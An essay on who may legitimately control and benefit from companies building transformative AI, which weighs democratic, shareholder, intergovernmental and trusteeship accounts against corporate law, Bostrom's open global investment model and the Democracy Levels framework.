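# Who should control the developers of transformative AI, and who should gain: accounts of legitimacy tested against real governance designs

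## What it means for control of an AI developer to be legitimate

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are building AI systems that could change how economies work and shift the balance of power between states. Who may rightly control such companies is partly a question for political philosophy, which studies what gives anyone the right to rule, and partly one for company law, which determines who can appoint directors, overrule managers and collect profits. Some people would give the deciding power to elected governments, others to shareholders, groups of countries or independent trustees. Still others care more about who benefits than about who holds the power.

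A hypothetical company has finished training a model that speeds up drug research and also finds security holes in hospital software. Its engineers expect their safeguards to stop most misuse, but not all. Release would bring in billions of dollars, and delay might let a rival take the market. The chief executive, the board, the investors, a regulator and the voters of the home country all have some claim to decide. People abroad whose hospitals run the same software also have a claim, though a less obvious one. Who should gain from the release is a separate question. Customers get the tool and shareholders get the profit, while patients bear a risk they may never hear of.

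Even the legal position can be hard to establish. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) looked into who could refuse such a release at Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company's prospectus did not make this clear, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates judges whether a model is safe enough, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can still halt the release.

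Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy, work and national security profoundly if fully deployed. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) defines it in nearly these words but applies the term only to systems that are also artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Companies and authors define AGI differently; *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Under the definition used here, a company can have transformative AI before it has transformed anything, and whoever controls its deployment controls much of what follows.

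### The right to rule, and the belief that someone has it

Legitimacy is the right to hold and use power. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that someone holds power rightly, and either can exist without the other. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) illustrates the difference with the World Trade Organization. People who dispute its legitimacy are arguing about whether it has the right to make rules, not about how many others approve of it. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he considered a regime legitimate when its participants had faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legal rules. An opinion poll could show whether an AI company is legitimate in Weber's sense, but not whether it has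 a right to its power.

Whether people believe a body is legitimate still matters in practice, since international bodies thrive only if democratic publics accept them. But on Buchanan and Keohane's account, a body that is in fact legitimate gives people a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like the particular order. Members of a club, for example, follow even a silly rule because they agreed to follow the club's rules. Similarly, if a safety committee has legitimate authority over releases, engineers who think the committee is wrong to block a model still have a reason not to work around its decision.

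Legitimacy is also a less demanding standard than justice. People disagree too deeply about justice to use it as a common standard, and anyone who withheld support from every unjust institution would weaken the institutions needed for progress towards justice.

A company may not need a right to rule. A bakery does not, because anyone who dislikes its bread can buy elsewhere. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that private associations govern their members mainly through voluntary compliance and fall back on the state's laws when that fails. If AI developers are like this, the right to control them is an ordinary property right. But the more their decisions affect people who cannot opt out, the greater the demand for a justification beyond ownership, and much of the disagreement is about how far those effects extend.

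Political theorists distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Scharpf took two of them from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy ("by") comes from people taking part, so that decisions express the preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy ("for") comes from decisions that solve common problems and do not abuse minorities. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) sets out the third, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process between input and output. It depends on whether decision-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups.

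For the hospital-software model, input legitimacy would mean that the people affected, or representatives they chose, had a say in the release. Throughput legitimacy would mean that the company published its test results, listened to outside experts and had to justify itself to someone who could penalise it. Output legitimacy would mean that the release did more good than harm.

These sources of legitimacy cannot freely replace one another. Schmidt and Wood report that many scholars assume good results can make up for little participation, or the reverse. A good process, by contrast, cannot make up for a lack of either, but a bad one can discredit both. This matters for AI companies, which often base their claim to trust on careful procedure. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) applies this argument to Anthropic's published principles for its models. He accepts that the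 company decides thoughtfully, but argues that openness and careful thought do not amount to authorisation by the public.

Abiri's further claim, that only democratic authorisation is enough, is more contestable. Buchanan and Keohane think it unrealistic to hold global institutions to the democratic standards of states. Another tradition grounds authority in expertise. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person normally has authority over others if they would act better on their own reasons by following that person's directives than by judging for themselves. A laboratory could appeal to this argument if it understands its model better than any legislature does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the expertise view reply that knowing best does not give someone the right to command. Arguments from good results face a related objection, which John Rawls and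 Jeremy Waldron raised against the utilitarians, that they offer nothing to convince the people who stand to lose.

### How a company is controlled

Anthropic is a Delaware company, as is OpenAI's business, and Delaware's rules are the usual starting point for large American firms. Shareholders elect the board of directors. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives the board the power to manage the company or oversee those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, but the decision to release a product ordinarily belongs to the board or the managers it has put in charge.

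Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in someone else's interest. Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves, and forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Courts enforce this second duty lightly. If most directors have no conflicting interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith, a judge will not second-guess the decision, even if it proves unwise. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

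Shareholders' voting power need not be proportional to the money they invest. Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it provide for a yearly election of directors and give each share one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule, as many do. Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* (2024) lets a company create classes of shares, each with its own profit rights and with full, limited or no voting rights.

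Suppose an invented company issues 100 shares, each bought for the same price and each earning the same dividend.

| Holders | Shares | Part of the money | Votes per share | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10 | 10% | 6 | 60 |
| Ordinary investors | 40 | 40% | 1 | 40 |
| Non-voting investors | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 100% | | 100 |

The founders supplied a tenth of the capital but cast 60% of the votes, so the other investors cannot outvote them even if they all agree. The founders can fill every seat on the board, and through the board they choose the chief executive.

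Now suppose a reckless release destroys $100 million of the company's value. The founders lose $10 million and everyone else loses $90 million. If the founders expect other benefits, including prestige, that are worth more than $10 million to them, they have a selfish reason to go ahead. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that such costs grow as the controller's stake shrinks, and show that holders of small stakes already dominate some of the largest American companies. Bebchuk noted on the podcast *The Voice of Corporate Governance* that about 30% of the votes is often enough for control in practice. The same arrangement can also protect a cautious founder from investors who want a quick release, so we can't tell from the share structure alone whether founders will use their power well.

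The example separates control rights from benefit rights. Control rights are powers to appoint or remove decision-makers, to stop a decision, or to change the rules. Benefit rights are claims on the money or services an organisation produces, and they may come with no control rights, as for the non-voting investors. Control rights can also come without benefit rights. Delaware law lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, so people with no claim on the profits can choose most of a board, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can.

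### Why company law may not be enough

Company law deals mostly with relationships that people enter by choice, such as buying shares, signing an employment contract or paying for a product. Scharpf cites a maxim of Roman law that those who consent cannot complain of the injury. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn test that reasoning with the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but shares in any risk of catastrophe from it. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a portion of the benefits if things go well.

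That conclusion gives her a right to benefit but no say in whether to take the risk, and a promised payment is worth little to someone the risk may kill. Letting an elected government decide would not fully solve her problem either, unless it were her own government. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where no voter had authorised the policy.

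A second worry is concentration of power, which Bostrom and colleagues think could happen in several ways. If machines replace workers, income shifts from wage earners to the smaller number of people who own capital. The first developer of vastly superhuman AI might gain a lead that no one could overcome. Automated surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of its public or its wider elite. They claim only that extreme outcomes are more likely during a transition to such AI than in ordinary times, not that these will happen. Even so, the checks in company law depend on a state strong enough to enforce them, and a sufficiently powerful company could make that enforcement less certain.

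Some decisions would also be hard to reverse. Light review by the courts makes sense for ordinary business risks because shareholders want directors to take chances, lose at most their investment if a product fails, and can elect a new board the following year. But once outsiders have used a released model to find weaknesses or build weapons, replacing the directors does not undo what they have done with it.

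But other dangerous industries are governed by company law plus regulation, and few people think their shareholders' control is illegitimate. Bostrom points to the firms that make most of America's advanced weapons, such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The government typically owns no stake in them but controls them by being their main customer, restricting what they may share with foreigners, placing its own staff in their plants and, if need be, ordering them to put its contracts first. Since directors may not break the law for profit, obeying every regulation is also part of their duty to the company.

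The reply shows that private ownership and strong public control can coexist, but it is less certain how well this applies to AI developers. They sell to the general public as well as to governments, which weakens the leverage governments have as customers. Bostrom himself expects ordinary rule-making to fall behind if AI advances very fast, and suggests that officials might then have to work inside the company. Regulators also answer only to their own country, so regulation doesn't change the position of the girl in Azerbaijan.

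### Five accounts and six tests

Five accounts of legitimate control address these difficulties. On the democratic account, people whose lives a decision will shape must be able to authorise and remove those who make it, through elections, laws and public bodies. On the shareholder account, control belongs to investors, and the most ambitious version would open ownership to investors worldwide. On a third account, many governments should jointly control a technology that endangers and enriches every country. Defenders of trusteeship would give the decisive votes to people with no financial stake and a duty to a public mission, because investors and politicians both have reasons to hurry. On the last account, control should be judged chiefly by its results, specifically by how widely people share in the gains.

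The accounts differ on who should hold power, but on all of them it matters whether that power is real, which can be examined case by case. A useful model is the scale in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades AI governance from strong to failing. For accountability, it follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in requiring that outsiders get information, can debate it with the decision-makers, and reach judgments that have consequences. The top grade requires an independent forum that has demonstrably enforced its judgments. A forum that depends on the company's own reports about itself is graded as strained. Six tests apply the same kind of scrutiny to control and to gain.

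| Test | What would count as passing |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes | A body independent of the managers can replace those who decide, without their agreement. |
| Who can stop a decision | Someone outside management can block a release before it happens, and the order binds. |
| Who can change the rules | The people whom the rules restrain cannot rewrite them alone. |
| Who gains | Named groups, including people who bear the risks, hold claims they can enforce. |
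| Who can find out | Outsiders learn what they need in time to act, and not only from the company. |
| Whether the check has held under pressure | The body has used its power against the wishes of managers or investors, and the decision stood. |

The last test is the hardest to pass, because a legal power can fail when someone tries to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later. A check that nobody has yet needed should count as unproven rather than failed. People who hold different accounts of legitimacy will also weigh the results differently. In the invented company, the founders have real power to fill the board. A believer in founders' rights may find that sufficient, while a democrat will want to know who can remove the founders.

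## The case for control that answers to citizens

A democrat would object to the invented company even if its founders and investors shared the votes equally, because the people whose lives its decisions shape would still have no vote. The argument for giving them a say is that AI developers exercise power over people, that anyone who holds such power must be able to justify it to those people as equals, and that only a procedure that gives them an equal say can provide that justification.

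### From power to an equal say

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) says that one person has power over another if the first can significantly affect the second's interests, options, beliefs or desires, but not the other way round. How much this power matters depends on the size of its effects, the range of choices it affects and the number of people one holder has power over. Exposing someone to a risk counts as affecting them, so the developer of the model that finds security holes in hospital software has power over patients who will never use the model.

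Developers also have a more everyday power over their users. In one training method, a copy of the model writes two answers to each prompt, another copy ranks them against written principles, and further training steers the model towards the kind of answer that ranked higher. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) describes this training, which companies call aligning the model with human values, as a way of governing users. Whoever passes a law against bomb-making, or trains a model not to explain it, decides what others may do. People can still break the law and face the penalty, but the model's refusal removes that option. Abiri points out that a team at Anthropic in San Francisco decided the values of a model that operates in dozens of countries.

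Technology companies can have power even over governments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, apps that traced infections worked properly on most phones only if they used a protocol that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he argues that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made the decision.

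In the second step, Lazar gives three objections to such power that apply even when its holder means well. People under someone's power risk wrongful interference, so they are less free. They stand below the holder in a hierarchy, so they are not equals. And they do not jointly shape the terms on which they live, so they lack collective self-determination. Good results do not remove these objections, because people are still subject to a ruler they cannot restrain. It therefore matters who holds power and how they use it, as well as what they use it for. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds its rulings mostly reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but thinks it lacks the authority to govern because it exists only by the company's choice. A safety committee that an AI company created for itself would lack authority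 for the same reason.

Lazar defends the third step by arguing that people disagree deeply about right and wrong, and that someone who settles their disputes without their authorisation treats their judgement as worth less than his own. People who had a say in choosing the decision-maker also have a weaker complaint when a careful decision turns out badly. That matters for a release that carries some risk however careful the company is.

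Erman and Furendal reach a similar conclusion in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* by asking who chooses the goals of governance. If we judge AI rules only by whether they prevent harm or raise productivity, we assume that somebody has already chosen the right goals. In a democracy, the people AI affects would choose those goals together, as equals. Companies can support this by being open and accountable, which makes them what Erman and Furendal call "agents of democracy". But nobody has authorised companies to decide on other people's behalf, so they are not "democratic agents".

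Authorisation can be indirect, however. Elected governments appoint the members of the European Commission, and the Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor compliance with humanitarian law. Under democratic control, a legislature could therefore let a regulator, or even a company's board, decide within limits, provided the legislature could take that authority back. Citizens would not need to vote on every release or own the company.

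The argument is weaker where people can go elsewhere, as the bakery's customers can. A user who dislikes one chatbot's refusals can try another. Lazar replies that people will not give up such systems altogether, so someone will hold this power over them. But he accepts that the need for authorisation grows with an institution's importance in people's lives. By that measure, patients at risk from attacks on their hospital have a much stronger claim to a say than someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone.

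The word "only" in the third step is harder to defend. Lazar supports it partly by arguing from history that no other arrangement has yet secured freedom, equality and self-determination together. That is good evidence about states, but it does not prove that every other way of controlling a company must fail. He also allows that a grave emergency might justify unaccountable power if nothing else would work.

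### Who counts as a citizen

Giving people an equal say requires deciding which people to include. Political theorists call this difficulty the boundary problem. A vote cannot solve it, since someone would first have to decide who could vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have an equal say in it. The all-subjected principle limits that say to people whom the decision-making body can force to follow its decisions.

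Suppose an American company releases a model that people in Kenya use. The two principles differ on who should have a say in the release.

| Person in Kenya | All-affected | All-subjected |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher who chooses to plan lessons with the model | Yes | No, because she can stop using it |
| A clerk whose ministry orders him to use it | Yes | He has a say in the ministry's order, but probably not in the release |
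| A patient whose hospital suffers an attack that the model made easier | Yes | No, because nobody is ordering her to do anything |

The all-subjected principle has the advantage of fitting existing political institutions. American voters can bind the company through American law, and Kenyan voters can restrict the model's use in Kenya. But an American who never uses the model then has a say over the law on its release, while the patient, who may die because of it, has none. It can also be unclear who counts as subjected. If a model governs people by removing options, as Lazar thinks, the teacher may be subject to the company's rules after all.

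The all-affected principle includes the patient, but it would give a vote to much of the world. Before a release, nobody knows exactly whom it will affect, and equal votes would ignore the difference between a small inconvenience and a threat to life. A panel chosen by lot could make the numbers manageable. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) points out that such panels can work for populations of any size, even the whole world. Someone would still need to authorise a global panel, and if the company did so alone, the panel would have the same weakness as Facebook's board.

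### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Many AI companies say they are democratising AI, but few mean that they are giving up control. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of the term. Democratising use makes AI easier for people to get and operate. Democratising development helps more people build or modify it. Democratising profits spreads the money that AI earns. Democratising governance gives people influence over decisions about the other three. In Kenya, these could mean a cheap chatbot for teachers, a model that local programmers can adapt, a share of the company's profits, and a say in whether the company should release the model.

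A company can let people use and develop AI without giving them a say in how it is governed. Stability AI, whose motto promised AI by and for the people, let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. But the tool can also produce fake images of real people, and the company decided to release it to everyone without giving the public a vote.

More democratic governance could even reduce access to AI. Seger and colleagues give the example of software that discovers drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much by using it, and some people could use it to find new poisons. Citizens might reasonably choose to license a few laboratories and make the resulting medicines available to all.

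The timing of public consultation also matters. Meta restricted its LLaMA language model to approved researchers and others it vetted, but a week later the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, had leaked onto the internet. No vote could have recalled them after that, so a company that opens up a model before consulting the public has already made the most important decision about it.

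### Degrees of democratic control

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much power over a decision an organisation has passed to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the scale for self-driving cars, on which control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. Here the levels describe a citizens' panel that considers how safe the hospital-software model must be before release.

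| Level | Role of the democratic process | The safety threshold for release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Managers set it. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The panel makes recommendations, and managers decide what to do with them. |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's threshold applies unless managers amend or veto it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's threshold applies, and managers cannot veto it if it is feasible and within the panel's remit. |
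| L4 | Starts automatically | Any model with a certain level of hacking skill must go to a panel. |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies, which check one another, decide when panels meet and how they work. |

To move up each level, managers must give up one more freedom: first to ignore the public, then to interpret its advice as they like, to veto its decisions, to choose when to ask it, and finally to design the procedure. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with principles from the public was arguably at L1. It could have reached L2 if the company had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the results, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the results.

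Ovadya and colleagues list three kinds of preparation that an organisation needs before it moves up. The process must be good enough, which means participants should represent the population, understand the issue, have time to deliberate and be hard to manipulate. The organisation must be able to delegate, including by binding itself legally and technically to the result. The public must know about the process, be willing to take part and have some way to hold the organisation to its promise. Moving up without these could bind an organisation to a badly made decision.

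The levels measure how much power a company has handed over, so a company can reach a high level without making a process democratic if it hands power to the wrong people. Ovadya and colleagues place the Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, because these bind Meta, Facebook's owner, but only at L1 for its broader policy advice. They note that nobody designed the board to represent the public.

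Not every decision belongs at L5. Ovadya and colleagues argue that the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. Their examples include setting the safety thresholds that very capable models must meet before release. The hospital-software model fits all three conditions.

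### Competence and speed

Few citizens can judge whether a safeguard will stop a skilled attacker. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions, but argue that many decisions about AI turn on values. Engineers can estimate how often an attack will succeed, but whether faster drug research is worth that risk to patients is a question of values. Citizens' assemblies have dealt with similarly complex questions after hearing from experts. This is a good answer to the objection as long as the experts are independent. If the company supplies all the evidence, it may in effect decide the outcome itself.

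Speed is a more serious problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn*, decision-makers often dismiss public participation as too slow, complex or costly. Some delay is avoidable, because citizens can set rules before a crisis and an L4 process can start as soon as a model reaches a known danger point. But Ovadya and colleagues themselves treat the need for an emergency response as a reason to aim for a lower level. A company that finds criminals using its model should be able to shut off access without calling a panel.

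Rivalry between countries makes delay riskier, because a less democratic country may overtake a democracy that slows its developers. Ovadya and colleagues reply that the point of staying ahead is to protect democratic values, which democratic control would put into practice. They add that better decisions might speed up innovation. The first point explains why a delay could be worth accepting, but neither shows that the delay would be short. The objection is therefore stronger against slow procedures for routine updates than against a few binding limits that everyone knows in advance.

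### Whether participation is the right remedy

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI. The first of his five objections is that the call rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a real demand for legitimation. This is plausible for much of a developer's daily work, but less so for decisions that put people at serious risk without their consent.

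He also considers wider participation redundant because it overlaps with existing ways of governing. Legislatures, regulators and courts do already govern technology, and where they have power over the developer, a separate citizens' panel may add little. But they offer much less to the Kenyan patient, whose own government has no such power.

Participation also consumes resources, and Himmelreich argues that this leads to injustices. For example, people with spare time and confidence can easily dominate public meetings. Choosing participants by lot and paying them would reduce the problem, as would asking for their time only when the stakes are high.

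His fourth objection is that broad participation is morally short-sighted and creates its own problems. A majority might approve a release whose dangers fall mainly on a minority, and more voting would not prevent this. The minority needs rights that the majority cannot override, and somewhere to enforce them.

Finally, Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. If a hiring tool discriminates, its victims probably need a law and an effective regulator more than seats on a design panel. His argument is persuasive when people already agree on what the injustice is, but less so when they disagree about which risks are worth taking, because someone then has to choose the goal before an agency can pursue it.

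Himmelreich would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government. The three-step argument allows indirect authorisation, so his proposal is compatible with it and he disagrees mainly about the method. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of the wider debate. They judge eight common sceptical arguments to be misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

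Other critics would start with workplace democracy, which gives employees power over the company through board seats (as in Germany), works councils or ownership. Employees have a good claim under the all-subjected principle, because managers can give them orders and dismiss them. They also know what the company is doing. In practice, staff who raise ethical concerns are often in a weak position, and large technology companies that talk about democratising AI have dismissed many of the people responsible for it. Managers who ignore their own experts are unlikely to listen to a panel of outsiders.

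This is a good argument for protecting and empowering employees, but not for leaving the public out. Staff who own shares may want a quick release as much as any other investor. If they all supported a reckless release, their vote would make it look more legitimate without making patients any safer. Even supporters of workplace democracy accept that the wider public needs some control over the company from outside.

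### The power to contest

When the company runs the voting or discussion, it can choose the participants and keep awkward questions off the agenda. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, therefore argue that people outside a company need ways to challenge its decisions. They draw on the idea that citizens control a government partly by going to courts and ombudsmen to challenge decisions that ignore the public interest. For such challenges to be possible, people must be able to organise, since individuals rarely have the money or expertise to take on a large company. Power must also be divided so that a company does not judge its own case, and challengers need information from independent sources, such as outside auditors.

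Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside participation, but there is a case for ranking contestation higher. A minority that loses every vote can still win a challenge. The right to challenge decisions also makes the boundary problem easier, because a person would need to show only that a decision threatened her, not that she belonged to the company's electorate. The Kenyan patient could join with others at risk and bring a case without anyone first organising a global vote.

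However, Erman and Furendal think democracy requires people to set the goals, and people who can only object to decisions do not set them. Most challenges also come after the decision, which is too late if a model's weights are already public. For open-weight releases, a right to contest would have to include advance notice and the power to suspend the release while an independent body hears the case. With both, it would protect the patient better than a vote at L1, which managers can ignore.

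## The case for shareholder control open to investors worldwide

Some people think shareholders should control AI developers, provided investors from every country can buy shares. The Kenyan patient, for example, cannot vote in American elections, but she may be able to buy a share in an American company. If the share carries a vote, she gets a small say in who runs the company as well as a claim on its profits.

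### Why shareholders usually hold the votes

A company's contracts set what it owes its lenders, employees and suppliers. Shareholders provide money that the company need never repay, and they own whatever is left after it has paid everyone else, so economists call them residual claimants. The right to elect the board protects them against managers who would waste their money. Without it, they would pay less for shares or not invest at all, and AI developers need a lot of capital. According to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.34 billion when it first sold shares to the public, more than any company before it. It had made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year.

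Being paid last also gives shareholders a reason to want good decisions. Suppose a company earns $10 billion and owes $9 billion of it to staff, suppliers and lenders. Those groups get the same $9 billion whether earnings rise or fall by a tenth, but the rise doubles what is left for shareholders and the fall leaves them with nothing.

A legal argument for shareholder control is that courts have long experience of protecting property, so investors know roughly what a share entitles them to. Some people would add the moral argument that founders, staff and investors built the company through voluntary agreements, so anyone who wants to take control from them needs a good reason.

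Taking votes away from shareholders may not remove the pressure for profit. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the influence of shareholders but left their missions exposed to "superstakeholders", the scarce talent and large technology companies on which AI start-ups depend heavily. Many of the people these start-ups depend on receive shares as pay, and an engineer who owns shares and can threaten to leave may have more influence than an investor with a vote.

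### Costs that fall on outsiders

The usual reply is that shareholders bear the company's risk but not society's. They can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so victims bear any harm the company cannot pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can release a model that has a 90% chance of raising the company's value by $20 billion and a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. If the harm occurs, the company pays out everything it has and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $400 billion.

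On average, the shareholders gain 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion, which is $8 billion. Including the victims' losses, the average result is 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $500 billion, a loss of $32 billion. Leaving aside any benefit to customers, the release does more harm than good on average, yet a board that served its shareholders faithfully would go ahead.

A legislature could change this calculation by making developers liable for more of the harm they cause and requiring them to insure against damages they could not pay themselves. A reader suggested this in the published comments on Bostrom's paper about open global investment. An insurer would charge more for a riskier release, which would give the company a reason to be careful. But insurers can also run out of money, and compensation does not help people who have died.

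Wider ownership might also encourage caution. Bostrom expects AGI to affect shareholders in so many ways that they would care about more than their profits. Suppose a release would raise the value of the shares by 20% if it goes well. Someone with $1,000 of shares would gain $200, but she would face the same danger as everyone else if it goes badly, so she might sensibly vote against it. Someone with $1 billion of shares would gain $200 million and, at one vote per share, have a million times as many votes. Letting in small investors therefore adds owners who have a reason to be careful, but it does not give them control.

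### The open global investment model

Bostrom's model, which he revised in August 2025, is an attempt to make shareholder control work for AGI. It has five core features:

1. Companies develop AGI, and people and institutions from many countries can buy their shares.
2. Legal and practical safeguards reduce the risk of expropriation, in which a government takes the company or its owners' profits.
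3. The companies have stronger internal governance than ordinary firms.
4. A government sets rules for responsible development, and may go into partnership with the companies.
5. Countries add international agreements and other measures where these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom says this model is close to how companies already develop AI. He would like to move closer to it, but thinks avoiding moves away from it, such as nationalisation, may matter more. He is not strongly convinced that it is the best option and offers it mainly for comparison with others.

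His main example is an American company called AGI Corp, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Investors all over the world buy them, including individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for governments. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity own a significant part of the company. The board meets more often than most and has its own resources for overseeing managers. Even countries that the United States considers rivals may invest, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country.

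AGI Corp could have several share classes. All would earn profits, but a class A share would carry one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. The company might reserve classes B and C for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, and give class C shares to founders and other key parties. Bostrom chose these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread. He does not say how many shares of each class there would be, but the effect on voting power can be large, as in this invented company with 1,000 shares.

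| Class | Shares | Part of the profits | Votes per share | Votes | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 1 | 900 | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 9% | 10 | 900 | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 84.7% |

A country that owned 20% of this company through class A shares would cast less than 2% of the votes. The limit on each country's holding would therefore matter less than the rules on who could buy class C shares.

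The model comes in two main versions. In the single-company version, governments help AGI Corp build a large lead with subsidies, tax breaks or rules that keep advanced chips from its competitors. It can also buy those competitors if the authorities agree not to enforce competition law. With no close rival, the company can pause to test its safeguards. The version with several companies is closer to the present situation. Competition limits each company's power and passes more of the gains to customers, but if one company refuses to sell a harmful product, another may sell it instead.

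Bostrom does not choose between them, because the choice depends on whether AGI is like earlier technologies or uniquely dangerous. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* gives a reason to worry about the version with several companies. In its economic model, safe AGI is possible and some funders will pay for it even at the expense of profit, but their organisation still cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking firms release. If this is right, careful shareholders at one company cannot ensure safety without rules that bind all the companies.

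### What governments could still do

The government of the country where the company is based would keep a lot of power. It could forbid a release, stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards, or insist on vetting technical staff. In the full version of this governance model, however, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

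Other governments could buy shares and regulate what the company sold in their own countries. They could also put diplomatic pressure on the company's host country. As a last resort, they could seize any of the company's data centres on their territory.

In a reply to readers, Bostrom describes the result as a kind of dual veto. A dangerous release would need the agreement of both the company and the host government, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's. The host government would pass the test of whether a party outside management can block a release, but small foreign shareholders would not.

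Investors would still have reason to fear expropriation. An AGI company might make enormous profits, become vital to national security and employ few people for its size, while the public blamed it for destroying jobs. Bostrom thinks this would make it a more tempting target than a weapons manufacturer. To reduce this risk, officials could promise to respect the company's property, and the company could place patents and other assets abroad, as some oil and mining firms do in unstable countries.

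He also suggests a technical safeguard in which several countries each hold a secret digital key and use it to send regular messages to the company's data centres. The data centres would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could halt the data centres by staying silent, but five could not. The switch is meant to let foreign investors' governments resist a seizure, but it could also stop a dangerous system, so the United States might never allow other countries to have it.

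Protecting investors and protecting the public can also conflict. A government that bans a release for several years could cost shareholders as much as a punitive tax would. Bostrom accepts that investors will need more reassurance the more deeply a government is involved. But a promise strong enough to reassure them might make officials hesitate to use their veto.

### Three reasons for the model

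Bostrom's first reason is that property law is well established and may be more reliable than a scheme invented for AGI. He compares it with international agreements. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. After the bomb was built, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Even when the Senate has approved a treaty, American courts will follow a later act of Congress that contradicts it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, however, requires the government to provide due process and fair compensation when it takes property, and foreign owners can sue for both.

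Bostrom acknowledges that legal protection of property has failed before in the United States. In the 1930s the government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War. Emergency laws also let it freeze foreigners' assets.

Compensation replaces the money owners lose in a seizure, but not their control. Bostrom himself cites the Black Hills, which the United States seized from the Sioux in 1876–77 in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded the tribe $100 million in 1980, but the tribe has refused the money because it wants the land. Shareholders in a seized AGI company might likewise win a good price for their shares, perhaps years later, without regaining their say over the technology. Property law therefore protects benefit rights better than control rights.

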